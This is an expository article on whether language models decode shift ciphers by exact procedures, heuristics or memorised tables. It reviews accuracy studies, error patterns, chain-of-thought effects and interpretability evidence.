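# Do neural networks decode ciphers by algorithm or by heuristic?

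## What it would mean for a network to run a decoding algorithm

Rot-3 is a shift cipher that moves every letter of a message three places forward in the alphabet, so CAT becomes FDW. Another shift cipher, rot-13, became a common way to hide puzzle solutions and plot spoilers on internet forums. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can often turn such text back into English, although nobody programmed them to do it. They learned this as a by-product of training, which consists mostly of predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing.

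A network that correctly decodes FDW as CAT could have reached the answer in several ways. It may have shifted each letter back by three. It may have been trained on text where FDW appeared next to CAT, since tutorials often use rot-3. Or it may have decoded only part of the ciphertext and filled in the rest because CAT is a common word. These methods can give different results on other strings, especially those that appear in no tutorial and don't decode to a dictionary word.

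### Decoding with the key and without it

Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. If c is the number of a ciphertext letter and k is the shift, the original letter x is

x = (c − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that counting back past A carries on from Z. In FDW, F is 5 and gives 2, which is C; D is 3 and gives 0, which is A; W is 22 and gives 19, which is T. A ciphertext B would need the wrap-around: 1 − 3 is −2, which becomes 24, or Y. The same rule holds for every letter, and no letter depends on its neighbours. The number k is the key, the information that fixes the mapping.

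With a known key, a coded message has exactly one correct decoding, which may be gibberish. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked three language models to decode words under all 25 shifts. The correct answers included ordinary words such as "mariner" and nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and the same rule produces both.

Breaking a cipher without the key is a different problem. There are only 25 shifts to try, and the usual method is to try them all and keep the result that reads as English. For FDW most of the candidates are junk like BZS, but a shift of five gives AYR, which is a town in Scotland. The string DUHQD is worse: it is ARENA under rot-3 and RIVER under rot-12, and no amount of care with the subtraction can choose between them. The choice has to come from knowledge about language and context, which probability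 theory expresses as

P(k | c) ∝ P(k) × P(x_k)

Here c is the whole ciphertext and x_k is the text that key k yields. P(k) is the probability of the key before seeing the ciphertext (rot-13 is a good first guess on a forum), and P(x_k), the output prior, is the probability of that text before seeing the ciphertext. Counting letters is a shortcut for finding the key. E is usually the most common letter in English, so the most common letter in a long ciphertext probably stands for E, and the distance between the two letters gives the shift.

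Favoring likely English is part of the correct method when the key is unknown, but it can cause errors when the key is known. Prabhakar and colleagues stated the shift in their prompts, so a model that replaced a correct nonsense string with a real word was wrong.

### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, and its description of the network's parts is convenient to follow here.

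Text enters as tokens, chunks that can be a single letter, a piece of a word or a whole word. This already complicates matters for a cipher, because the rule above works on letters while the network receives chunks. Any letter-by-letter procedure first has to recover the spelling of each token. (Prabhakar and colleagues used only seven-letter words that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into one token of three letters and one of four, to keep this from muddying their results.)

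The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. In each layer, attention computes a weighted sum of information from different positions for every position. In a language model, this sum includes only the current and earlier positions. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network both add their results to the existing vector. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

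One such run, called a forward pass, produces one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again. To decode FDW, attention could carry the "3" of "rot-3" to the place where the network needs it, and a feed-forward layer could do the subtraction. But the network has the same number of layers for rot-12 as for rot-1, so a procedure that steps back one letter at a time could run out of layers. Chain of thought eases this limit because the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, for instance that F becomes C and D becomes A, and later passes can use each written step as input.

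One way to look inside a network is to train a linear probe, a simple readout that predicts a quantity such as the shift k from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that quantity in an accessible form, but the network may not use it.

The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last and shows which token the network would predict from it. On FDW, it might show at what depth CAT becomes the top prediction, but it is less informative about how the network reached that answer.

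Ablation means removing or blocking part of a network to see what fails. If the network can no longer decode but still spells normally, that part probably matters for the cipher in particular. If ablation has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because networks often contain other parts that can do the same job.

Activation patching replaces a network's internal state on one input with the corresponding state from another input. A researcher could run the network on FDW once with the instruction "rot-3" and once with "rot-5", then copy the state that seems to hold the shift from the second run into the first. If the output changes from CAT to AYR, that state carries the shift and the output depends on it.

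### Procedures, heuristics and tables

An exact procedure, such as the subtraction rule, is a compact set of steps that gives the right output for every valid input in its range, common or rare. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right output for some inputs or narrows the possible answers, but is not guaranteed to work for the rest. An example is "a three-letter word in a cipher tutorial is probably CAT or DOG". A lookup table is a set of stored input-output pairs, from which the network recalls outputs instead of computing them.

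These definitions are awkward to apply because a table can hold any function on a finite set of inputs. A table for single letters under all 25 shifts has 26 × 25 = 650 entries. Yang and colleagues give a construction by which a feed-forward layer computes any true-or-false function of a fixed number of bits exactly. Five bits are enough to write a letter and five more to write the shift, so a transformer can hold the whole letter table without error. Their constructions also let a transformer decode by arithmetic, because a feed-forward layer can exactly compute subtraction and any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. The wrap-around past A needs three such pieces. One leaves the difference alone if it is zero or more, another adds 26 if it is −1 or less, and a steep line joins the two over the gap, where no whole number falls. The table and the subtraction give the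 same answer for every letter and every shift, so only an inspection of the network's interior could tell them apart.

A table for decoding whole seven-letter strings would need some 200 billion entries, because there are about eight billion such strings and 25 shifts. A network that decodes arbitrary seven-letter strings therefore has to use the fact that each letter can be decoded separately, and the simplest way may well be to apply the 650-entry table to each of the seven letters. That is an exact procedure that uses a table. Long multiplication is similarly a general method that relies on memorised products of single digits.

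The word "algorithm" is part of the difficulty. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges stand for operations on abstract data. A program implements the algorithm if its steps correspond to those edges and do the same thing to the program's representation of the data. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which textbooks give in two versions, one with repeated subtraction and one with a remainder operation. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program can implement the remainder version without implementing the subtraction version if it finds the remainder in some other way.

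The same is true of shift ciphers. A network that steps back one letter k times implements "subtract k", but so does a network that uses the 650-entry table and does no stepping at all. The question of whether a network runs "the" decoding algorithm is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which operations count as single steps.

Errors alone cannot show that a network lacks a general decoding procedure, because it may apply the right rules unreliably. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish symbolic reasoning, which applies fixed rules and should decode every shift cipher perfectly, from noisy reasoning, which applies the same rules with some chance of error at each operation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network steps back one letter at a time, with a 1% chance of error at each step. It would decode a seven-letter word correctly about 93% of the time under rot-1, which takes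 7 steps, and about 43% of the time under rot-12, which takes 84. Accuracy falls even though the network uses the same method for both.

### Marks that can tell them apart

Compactness is the most basic of these. An algorithm covers many inputs with a short description. Theorists make this precise for inputs of any length through uniformity. Yang and colleagues let a constructed transformer's parameters depend on the maximum input length N, but they prefer constructions in which the parameters can be computed quickly from N. Without such a limit, one could hard-code separate answers for each length and even "solve" problems that no algorithm solves.

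It is hard to judge how compact a trained network's computation is by counting the parts involved. Because many settings of the weights can implement the same function, Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for small subspaces of a network's activity that are necessary and sufficient for a task and that recur across separately trained networks. In networks trained on modular addition, these cores were compact at first and then grew as training continued, while the same computation spread over many redundant copies. A large number of active parts may therefore have a short description, and compactness should be judged by that description.

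A second sign that a network runs an algorithm is that it succeeds about equally often on rare and common inputs. Shift ciphers suit this test because rot-12 and rot-13 use the same rule with a different number, but rot-13 is far more common online. A network can also use both an algorithm and heuristics. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports an algorithmic channel alongside heuristics in transformers trained to judge which points in a web of links are connected. Training on graphs too spread out for the model's capacity strengthened the heuristics. A model trained only on graphs within its capacity handled test graphs made of chains, a kind absent from its training, while a model trained without that restriction did not. Both models were capable of the algorithm, but the training data determined how much they relied on it.

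The pattern of a model's errors is better evidence of how it decodes than the number of errors. If a model answers CBT for FDW, it looks like it miscounted by one place on the middle letter. DOG looks like a guess at a common short word. BAT could be either, so researchers need many errors before they can conclude much. Prabhakar and colleagues predict that, across many words, noise will lower accuracy as the number of operations grows, memorisation will raise it for common keys, and reliance on the output prior will raise it for common words. They also point out that one model can show all three effects at once.

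None of this looks inside the network, and the subtraction and the letter table above would pass every behavioural test equally well. What remains is to find the internal quantities that cause the output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put the question of algorithm or heuristics to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They found that the network represents future optimal moves internally and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on those representations. For a shift cipher the corresponding quantities would be the ciphertext letter, the key and their difference. (Formal tests of such claims are a subject of their own.)

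### The "bag of heuristics" and its critics

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, claims that "a bag of heuristics" is a useful model of all neural network computation. On this view, each layer contains many small functions learned from the training data, later layers use their outputs, and the network generalises by combining them in ways not seen in the training data. A network may still search or plan, but it would do so using heuristics. The author guesses that each forward pass involves a thousand to a million heuristics, and says in a footnote that this number is made up.

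The post relies on studies of networks that do arithmetic or play the board game Othello, in which researchers found that the networks use many narrow rules. It also acknowledges that this evidence is biased, because simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures and researchers are therefore likely to report more of them.

A critic in the comments thought the hypothesis too loose to test. Any forward pass can be broken into simple functions, the critic argued, but a computer built from simple logic gates is still nearly incomprehensible. The critic suggested limits that would make the hypothesis more testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it and pass on no more than 30 bits. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before adding limits, but acknowledges in the post that the hypothesis can fit any behaviour if the bag of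 heuristics is large enough.

Another commenter used shift ciphers to argue that the models contain some general procedure alongside their heuristics. A bag of heuristics with no compact description should do best on the most common cipher, rot-13, and a general procedure should do best on the simplest, rot-1. Prabhakar and colleagues had found a spike in accuracy at rot-13, but also much better results on rot-1 than a pure bag of heuristics would predict, at least when the models wrote out a chain of thought. On its own, the rot-1 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because rot-1 is common in tutorials as well as easy, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. The better evidence is that accuracy mostly falls as the shift grows towards the middle of the alphabet and recovers towards 25, which the popularity of particular ciphers does not readily explain.

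The post's author was unpersuaded at first and suggested that the model may have learned heuristics that move a letter from one place to the next, and can chain only so many of them together. Accuracy would then fall as the shift grows, with no general reasoning involved. But this is very nearly a description of noisy stepping, and the author soon allowed that such a set of heuristics might count as an algorithm under the commenter's definition. The commenter had drawn on circuit theory to define an algorithm as a finite description of a fast parallel circuit for every input size. By this standard, composed heuristics qualify if a short rule generates them all, as "for each letter, the one before it" generates the 26 single steps of the alphabet.

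Much of the disagreement was therefore about words. In the post, any simple Boolean, arithmetic or lookup function counts as a heuristic, even if it never errs, so an exact decoder built from exact parts is still a bag of heuristics. If a heuristic is instead defined as a rule that isn't guaranteed to give the right answer, the same decoder is an exact procedure. The classification of the chess result also depends on the definition. The post's author was unsure whether Leela had learned look-ahead in general or a set of specialised multi-move patterns, and thought that heuristics could describe the network's workings in either case.

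It is still a factual question whether the network reuses the same steps across letters and keys. Suppose it decodes by stepping back one letter at a time, and a researcher disables the step from B to A. D under rot-3 should now fail, because it passes through C and B to reach A, and F under rot-5 should fail too. F and W under rot-3 should still decode to C and T. If the network instead stores 650 separate pairs, disabling the pair for D under rot-3 should affect only that decoding and leave F under rot-5 intact.

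## What accuracy and errors on shift ciphers show

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded rot-13 messages with 51% accuracy when the correct output was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. The prompt stated the shift, so GPT-4 could have decoded every message with the same subtraction, and the probability of the answer should not have affected its accuracy.

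They had predicted the gap from the way language models learn. Next-word prediction teaches a network which sequences of words are likely, and they expected this to affect its answers even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They also expected better results on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as rot-2, and both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 decoded it much more accurately, although rot-2 is much easier for a person to decode by counting letters.

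To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues started from 100 sentences on the news site Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Swapping in unlikely words of the same length gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the middle of that gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also checked that the models knew how their tokens are spelled. Both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, which makes spelling an unlikely main cause of the failures. (Ciphertext breaks into odder fragments than ordinary words do, so the check isn't conclusive.)

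The wrong answers are more informative than the percentages. Under rot-2, GPT-4 turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", which keeps most of the letters. In a rot-13 message, "Annathon" became "Annabeth" and "Copyright" became "Prophetic", a word of the same length with many of the same letters. But under rot-12, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" became "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, but little else survives. Here the model seems to have guessed a sentence of roughly the right shape, while in the other cases it seems to have decoded part of the text and filled in the rest with plausible words. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples show that both kinds of error occur but not how often.

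When GPT-4 decoded a shuffled sentence correctly, as it did 13% of the time, it must have recovered most of the sentence from the letters. Nobody could guess the one about the jungle of dogs from word lengths and a feel for English.

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked the models to answer without a chain of thought. They claimed only that some cases are harder than others, not that the models were incapable of the hard ones.

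### All 25 shifts, with words and nonsense

Prabhakar and colleagues tested all 25 shifts to separate a shift's difficulty from its popularity. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to score seven-letter strings by how likely each was to end the sentence "The word is". They then chose 150 strings for each of five bins, evenly spaced in log probability. The top bin held words like "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom one held strings like "levjspx". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings per bin and kept the other 50 to check a statistical model of the results. The 500 test strings, each encoded with 25 shifts, gave 12,500 decodings for each prompt.

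There were four prompts. The first described the cipher, gave one solved example and asked for the answer. The second showed the example solved letter by letter and asked the model to do the same. The third added arithmetic, with the model converting each letter to a number using a supplied table, subtracting the shift modulo 26, and converting the result back to a letter. The fourth used only numbers, so the model had to turn a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 into 18, 19, 0, 24 for a shift of 13.

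With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. Writing out the letters raised its average to 32%, and the arithmetic version raised it further. On the number sequences, GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift, and most of the remaining errors were answers cut off by the length limit.

This last result suggests that GPT-4 had a general rule for shifting, since it could reliably subtract modulo 26 when the inputs and outputs were numbers. Its errors on letters must therefore come largely from the extra steps that letters require, such as finding their positions in the alphabet or joining seven of them into a string that may not be a word. A model that has a procedure for one format may also not use it in another.

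For the letter task, Prabhakar and colleagues plotted the accuracy they would expect from four ways of decoding. An exact rule would give a flat line at 100%, and a noisy rule would give a slope. Memorisation would give a tall peak at rot-13. If the model relied on the output prior, the curves for common words and nonsense would be far apart.

GPT-4's curve had traces of everything except the flat line. Accuracy fell from rot-1 to rot-12 and recovered towards rot-25, with a spike at rot-13, and common words did much better than nonsense throughout. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B followed similar trends. To check that the pattern was more than an impression, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct answer as a weighted sum of several quantities:

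log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ log P(ciphertext) + b₂ log P(answer) + b₃ freq(k) + b₄ k + b₅ min(k, 26 − k)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer and freq(k) is how often shift k occurs in C4, a large public collection of web text. The last term is the shorter distance between the two letters, going either way round the alphabet. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and both measures of distance had significant effects (p-value < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). The probability of the ciphertext was not a significant predictor.

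With thousands of observations, even a weak effect can produce a tiny p-value, so the size of the accuracy gaps matters more. For rot-13, accuracy rose from 26% on the least probable strings to 70% on the most probable. The regression also uses C4 as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

### A procedure that slips

The sloping part of the curve is what unreliable counting predicts, as in the earlier example with a 1% chance of error at each single-place step. If the network counts in whichever direction is shorter, it decodes a seven-letter word correctly with probability

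0.99^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

If a network decodes a seven-letter word by moving each letter one place at a time, and each step is 99% accurate, it will get the whole word right about 93% of the time for rot-1 and about 40% of the time (0.99⁹¹) for rot-13. For rot-25, accuracy returns to 93% if the network can move each letter forward one place. A network that could only count backwards would need 175 steps and would get about 17%. GPT-4's accuracy recovers at high shifts, which suggests that it can use both directions.

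The letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps support this. For shifts from 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out which shift each written letter corresponded to, and found peaks at the requested shift and at 26 minus that shift. When told to undo rot-20, the model sometimes moved letters forward 20 places instead of back 20, which is the same as forward six. Someone who knew the rule but confused the two directions would make this mistake, and it is hard to see how guessing a plausible word would produce it.

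Under the counting model, accuracy should be lowest at rot-13, slightly below rot-12 and rot-14. Accuracy well above the trend of its neighbours therefore suggests memorisation, which is how Prabhakar and colleagues interpret the spike. But some of the spike may arise because moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter, so the left-right confusion does no harm at rot-13, while it can cause errors at any other shift. Comparing rot-13 with rot-12 or rot-2 has the same problem if the model tends to confuse directions.

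The slope also has more than one possible explanation. Accuracy could fall with distance even if the network doesn't count but stores a separate answer for every letter and shift. The curve would be flat if all the stored answers were equally reliable, but some may be more reliable than others. The alphabet appears in order all over the internet, so a network could have learned that C comes just before D much better than it has learned which letter comes eleven places before Q. Distinguishing counting from recall therefore requires the kind of intervention on single steps described earlier, because the curve alone is consistent with both.

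### How a prior can overrule the letters

McCoy and colleagues explain the influence of probable answers with Bayes' rule:

P(text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text fits the ciphertext, and the second is the output prior. If the network decodes the cipher exactly, the first factor is zero for every text but the correct one, so all other texts score zero whatever their prior. If the decoding is noisy, several candidates have positive scores, and the prior helps determine which scores highest.

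Prabhakar and colleagues use the strings STAZ and STAY to illustrate such a choice. Suppose the ciphertext is FGNM, which is STAZ under rot-13, and the network reads a letter correctly 90% of the time and is off by one place in each direction 5% of the time. It reads the last letter as Z. The probability of that reading is 0.9 if the text is STAZ and 0.05 if it is STAY, so the odds from the letters alone are 18 to 1 for STAZ. But STAY is a common word, and if its prior odds over STAZ are 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000 to 18, or about 56 to 1, for the wrong answer.

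The evidence from the letters would outweigh the preference for likely text only if the network read them much more accurately. With slips of 0.05% in each direction, the evidence for STAZ would rise to about 2,000 to 1, making STAZ twice as probable as STAY overall. A preference for likely text is therefore evidence of noise in the reading. It doesn't show that the network has no procedure, since a network that applied the right rule to every letter with occasional slips would have the same preference. McCoy and colleagues also say that a model need not compute the two factors separately to behave as if it did.

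Most messages that people encipher are in English, so a decoder that makes errors will usually be more accurate on them if it prefers English words and corrects STAZ to STAY. The same preference lowers its accuracy on a test where half the answers are nonsense.

By the same arithmetic, a word that differs from the true text by one such slip needs a prior of more than 18 to 1 to be the more probable answer, and one that differs by three slips needs more than 18³, or about 5,800 to 1. So at a given level of noise, misspelled common words should be harder than random strings that resemble no word, because a model should be more likely to replace them with a real word. *GardenBench* (2026), a set of small tests meant for daily use, includes a cipher suite that puts spelling errors into the target words and checks whether a model reproduces each error or corrects it without saying so. It also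 has harder ciphers, such as one that multiplies the letter's number before adding a shift, and others whose shift changes with the letter's position.

### When the steps and the answer disagree

The letter-by-letter prompt made GPT-4 write down each decoded letter, so Prabhakar and colleagues could compare the string those letters spelled with the model's final answer. They did this for 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings under two shifts.

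| Strings and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

The first two columns add up to the number of strings for which every letter the model wrote in its steps was right. Under rot-13 this is 16 for common words and 16 for nonsense, and under rot-4 it is 26 and 21. The steps were therefore about equally accurate for both, but the final answers were right more often for common words, by 70 to 26 under rot-13 and 53 to 8 under rot-4. In these cases the prior mostly affected how the model put the letters together after writing them.

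GPT-4 gave the right final answer for 34 of the 74 common words with faulty steps under rot-4, and the wrong one for 14 of the 21 nonsense strings with perfect steps. Prabhakar and colleagues report that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, but in three of these four groups the final answers were right more often. The exception was nonsense under rot-4.

Noisy reading alone does not easily explain the spoiled strings, because the correct letters were already there to copy. The account could still hold if GPT-4 treats its own steps as unreliable evidence. Giving them less weight would be reasonable, since 79 of the 100 nonsense strings under rot-4 had at least one wrong letter. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the behavior as over-reliance on the prior. On either explanation, the fault lies in how GPT-4 combined the letters with its prior expectations rather than in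 its ability to shift them.

The nonsense row for rot-13 has the best sign that GPT-4 had a second way to reach the answer. In 19 cases the steps were wrong but the final string was right, compared with one case under rot-4. The prior can't explain this, because it doesn't help with a string like "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised rot-13, so it could also go directly from ciphertext to plaintext, and that it weighed this against its written steps. It probably didn't memorise whole strings, since there is no reason for the enciphered form of "xcbrouw" to appear online. It more likely memorised the table of 26 letter pairs for rot-13, perhaps along with common fragments. If so, it memorised a table that covers every possible message, and using that table is an exact procedure if the entries are reliable.

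Under the counting model, a 5% failure rate per single-place step would give fully correct written steps for about 24% of strings under rot-4, which is close to GPT-4's result. The same rate would give under 1% for rot-13, where GPT-4 managed 16%. GPT-4's written steps for rot-13 were therefore much better than counting at that error rate allows, though part of the difference may again be because shifting the wrong way at rot-13 gives the same letter.

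Two further experiments examined what the written steps do. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. Many of the answers were now words such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram", as one would expect if GPT-4 relies more on the prior probability of words when it has little evidence from decoding. When the researchers corrupted the solved example in the prompt, by replacing its decoded letters at random or by demonstrating rot-14 under the name of rot-13, accuracy barely changed. GPT-4 evidently took only the format from the example and relied on what it already knew about the cipher.

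How closely an answer follows the steps seems to depend on what the steps contain. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares models that write out the problem's current state after every step with models that do so rarely or never. In models that wrote the state every time, at most 3% of correct answers came after incorrect reasoning, even when the experimenters disturbed the reasoning. When the experimenters inserted a state from a different problem, these models continued from the inserted state. Models that rarely wrote the state often reached the right answer through a wrong derivation. The tasks were not ciphers, but GPT-4 was similar to these latter models in that its steps recorded single letters and never the partly assembled word.

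### Reasoning models and newer tests

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on some of their earlier tasks. On shift ciphers it was much more accurate than the models tested before it, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the output, ranging from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable.

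The effect of the cipher's popularity was harder to find. o1 did about equally well with rot-13 and rot-12 on probable sentences, and did better with rot-13 only on less probable ones. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but reported their length, and o1 used far more tokens on rot-12, the rarer cipher, even where accuracy was nearly the same. Using more tokens can therefore hide a difference in difficulty that would otherwise show up in accuracy.

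McCoy and colleagues suggested two possible sources of o1's preference for likely text. It might arise as the model generates each token, as in earlier models, or when it chooses among several lines of reasoning and favours the one with the most plausible result. They could not check either explanation because o1's reasoning was hidden.

Later models with visible reasoning give some support for the idea of a biased choice. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tests models on shift ciphers because anyone can generate endless new examples, so having seen old ones in training gives little advantage. The test used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of invented ones. When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had to decode the invented words, its reasoning was full of doubts about the output because it looked wrong, and it reached the token limit without settling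 on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the one such text it was given, but its reasoning also contained repeated objections that the result did not make sense in English. Neither prompt warned that the plaintext might be gibberish, so the doubt was understandable. A test that gave this warning would measure decoding more cleanly.

Most of the benchmark's results concern GPT-4o, the only model tested that had much success with whole texts. When Musawi and Lu did not specify an answer format, GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings and decoded all the English texts at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9. With invented words, it decoded 28%, 40% and 32% at the same shifts. The well-known shift of 3 therefore had an advantage only when the answer was English. With 25 texts in each group, the differences among the results for invented words are too small to mean much.

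Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had probably memorised how common words look in rot-3. Memorisation may explain part of the gap between English and invented words, but noisy reading combined with a strong prior would also produce a large gap, even without any memorised pairs. Exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs with every character correct, also makes modest noise look drastic. A model that gets each letter right 90% of the time will get all of a twelve-letter text right only 28% of the time. GPT-4o did much better on single characters than on whole texts. Over encoding and decoding together, it got the first character right in 84% to 98% of cases, and at shifts of 6, 9 and 12 it did slightly better on invented words than on English.

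Musawi and Lu's most puzzling result came from asking GPT-4o to write a lookup table for the shift before giving its answer. Every mapping in its valid tables was correct, yet at a shift of 6 it got only 10% of English texts completely right, and none of the invented ones. It also wrote decoding programs that ran correctly every time, although the answers it gave alongside them were often wrong. Musawi and Lu take this as a sign that the model had memorised the tables and programs. Memorised or not, a correct table helps only if the network looks up each letter in order and copies the result.

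Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which should give "udnler coptzh". All five answers were wrong. Four had the right letters with two neighbours swapped, and the other had an S in place of a T. R1 could produce correct intermediate steps and then fail to assemble them correctly.

Instructions can fix some failures. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that has a model work out a general strategy for a task and then adds it to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the gains were larger for rare shifts, perhaps because the new prompts explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. If so, some errors on rare shifts came from a missing step that the models could carry out once the prompt explained it. At rot-10, however, the method improved Llama 3.1 405B while GPT-4o got worse.

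The models in that 2026 study are older, and detailed curves for the current generation are harder to find. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave several chatbots a rot-13 message in April 2026 and found that even those sold as "instant" could read it. But one message of ordinary English in the most familiar cipher is weak evidence of how they would do on rarer shifts or on nonsense.

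Evidence from other tasks also suggests that newer models need fewer written steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models on 43 benchmarks, most unrelated to ciphers, without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5, from 2026, correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. GPT-4's score of zero on most shifts without written steps may therefore not hold for its successors.

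However, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found across 28 ciphers that models' ability to reason in a cipher still correlates with how common the cipher is in their training data.

A model may also be biased towards certain keys. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tests for this by giving models random lowercase strings and asking which shift produced them. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model. The experiment uses small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and it separates this bias from the bias towards certain words that the decoding tests measure.

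### What a score near 100% leaves undecided

If a model decodes 100 strings out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time gets a perfect score on such a test about once in 20 attempts. Differences between ciphers also disappear when accuracy is near 100%. On probable sentences, o1's accuracy barely differed between rot-12 and rot-13, but its token counts showed that rot-12 was harder.

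The choice of messages matters more, because a network can score high on English even if its reading of individual letters is quite noisy. A network that misreads 5% of letters reads about 70% of seven-letter words without a mistake. If its prior corrects nearly all the others, it will score close to 100% on English. On nonsense, the same network will get at most about 70%, because there are no familiar words to guide the corrections.

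A high score on newly generated nonsense, at common and rare shifts alike, would be much stronger evidence. It would rule out recall of whole words, and the prior could contribute almost nothing. What the score shows about the network would still depend on how the model produced its answer. If it wrote and ran a program, the computer did the decoding, and the score reflects the network's ability to write the program. If it wrote out each letter, the network only had to do one small subtraction or lookup at a time, with the rest recorded in the text. A model that answers at once has to do all of this in the forward passes that produce the answer.

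Even a perfect score under that last condition would not show which method the network uses, because subtraction, reliable stepping and the 650-entry letter table all give the same output.

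## What has been seen inside networks as they handle ciphers

Telling these methods apart requires examining the network's activations, which few researchers have done while a language model handles a cipher. Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, call the subject "largely understudied". They tested ten ciphers on 15 common words, such as "water", "machine" and "horse". Three of their models were small and had public weights, so they could inspect them. They used the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5, only to compare accuracy.

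Each word appeared in two tasks. In the translation task, the model received the English word and had to encipher it. In the reverse-dictionary task, it received a short definition and had to find the word before enciphering it. Elsewhere, the paper describes this second task as turning an enciphered word back into English, which makes some of the internal readings hard to interpret. The prompts included two or three solved examples and an instruction to answer without reasoning. An answer counted only if every character was right.

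| Correct answers out of 30 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Rot-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |

Leetspeak swaps letters for digits that look like them, so "water" becomes "w4t3r". Pig Latin rearranges the letters of a word, and Base64 rewrites data in an alphabet of 64 characters. On the other five ciphers, which included Morse code and binary, GPT-5 made no mistakes and Qwen got between two and seven answers right. Across all five, Llama got two answers right and Gemma got none.

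The zeros understate the models' performance. Many of Llama's and Gemma's answers were wrong by only one or two characters, which could result from either errors in a letter-by-letter method or patchy recall. GPT-5's near-perfect scores are hard to use as evidence about a single forward pass, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and may have done hidden reasoning even when told not to think.

### Where the English word appears

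Gross and colleagues then applied the logit lens to prompts that the open models had answered correctly. When a model turned cipher into English, the lens showed the whole English word appearing as one token, with no letter-by-letter decoding.

In the other direction, from English to cipher, the models formed the English word before the cipher characters. When Llama wrote "water" in Leetspeak, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. Around layer 28 it began to shorten to "wat", "wa" and then "w", and the cipher characters appeared only in the last two layers. For the next token, "water" changed to "ate" and then to the correct "4". Qwen followed the same order within its final five layers. Gross and colleagues compare this with translation between natural languages, where earlier studies found that models form an English word in the middle layers and convert it to the target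 language near the end.

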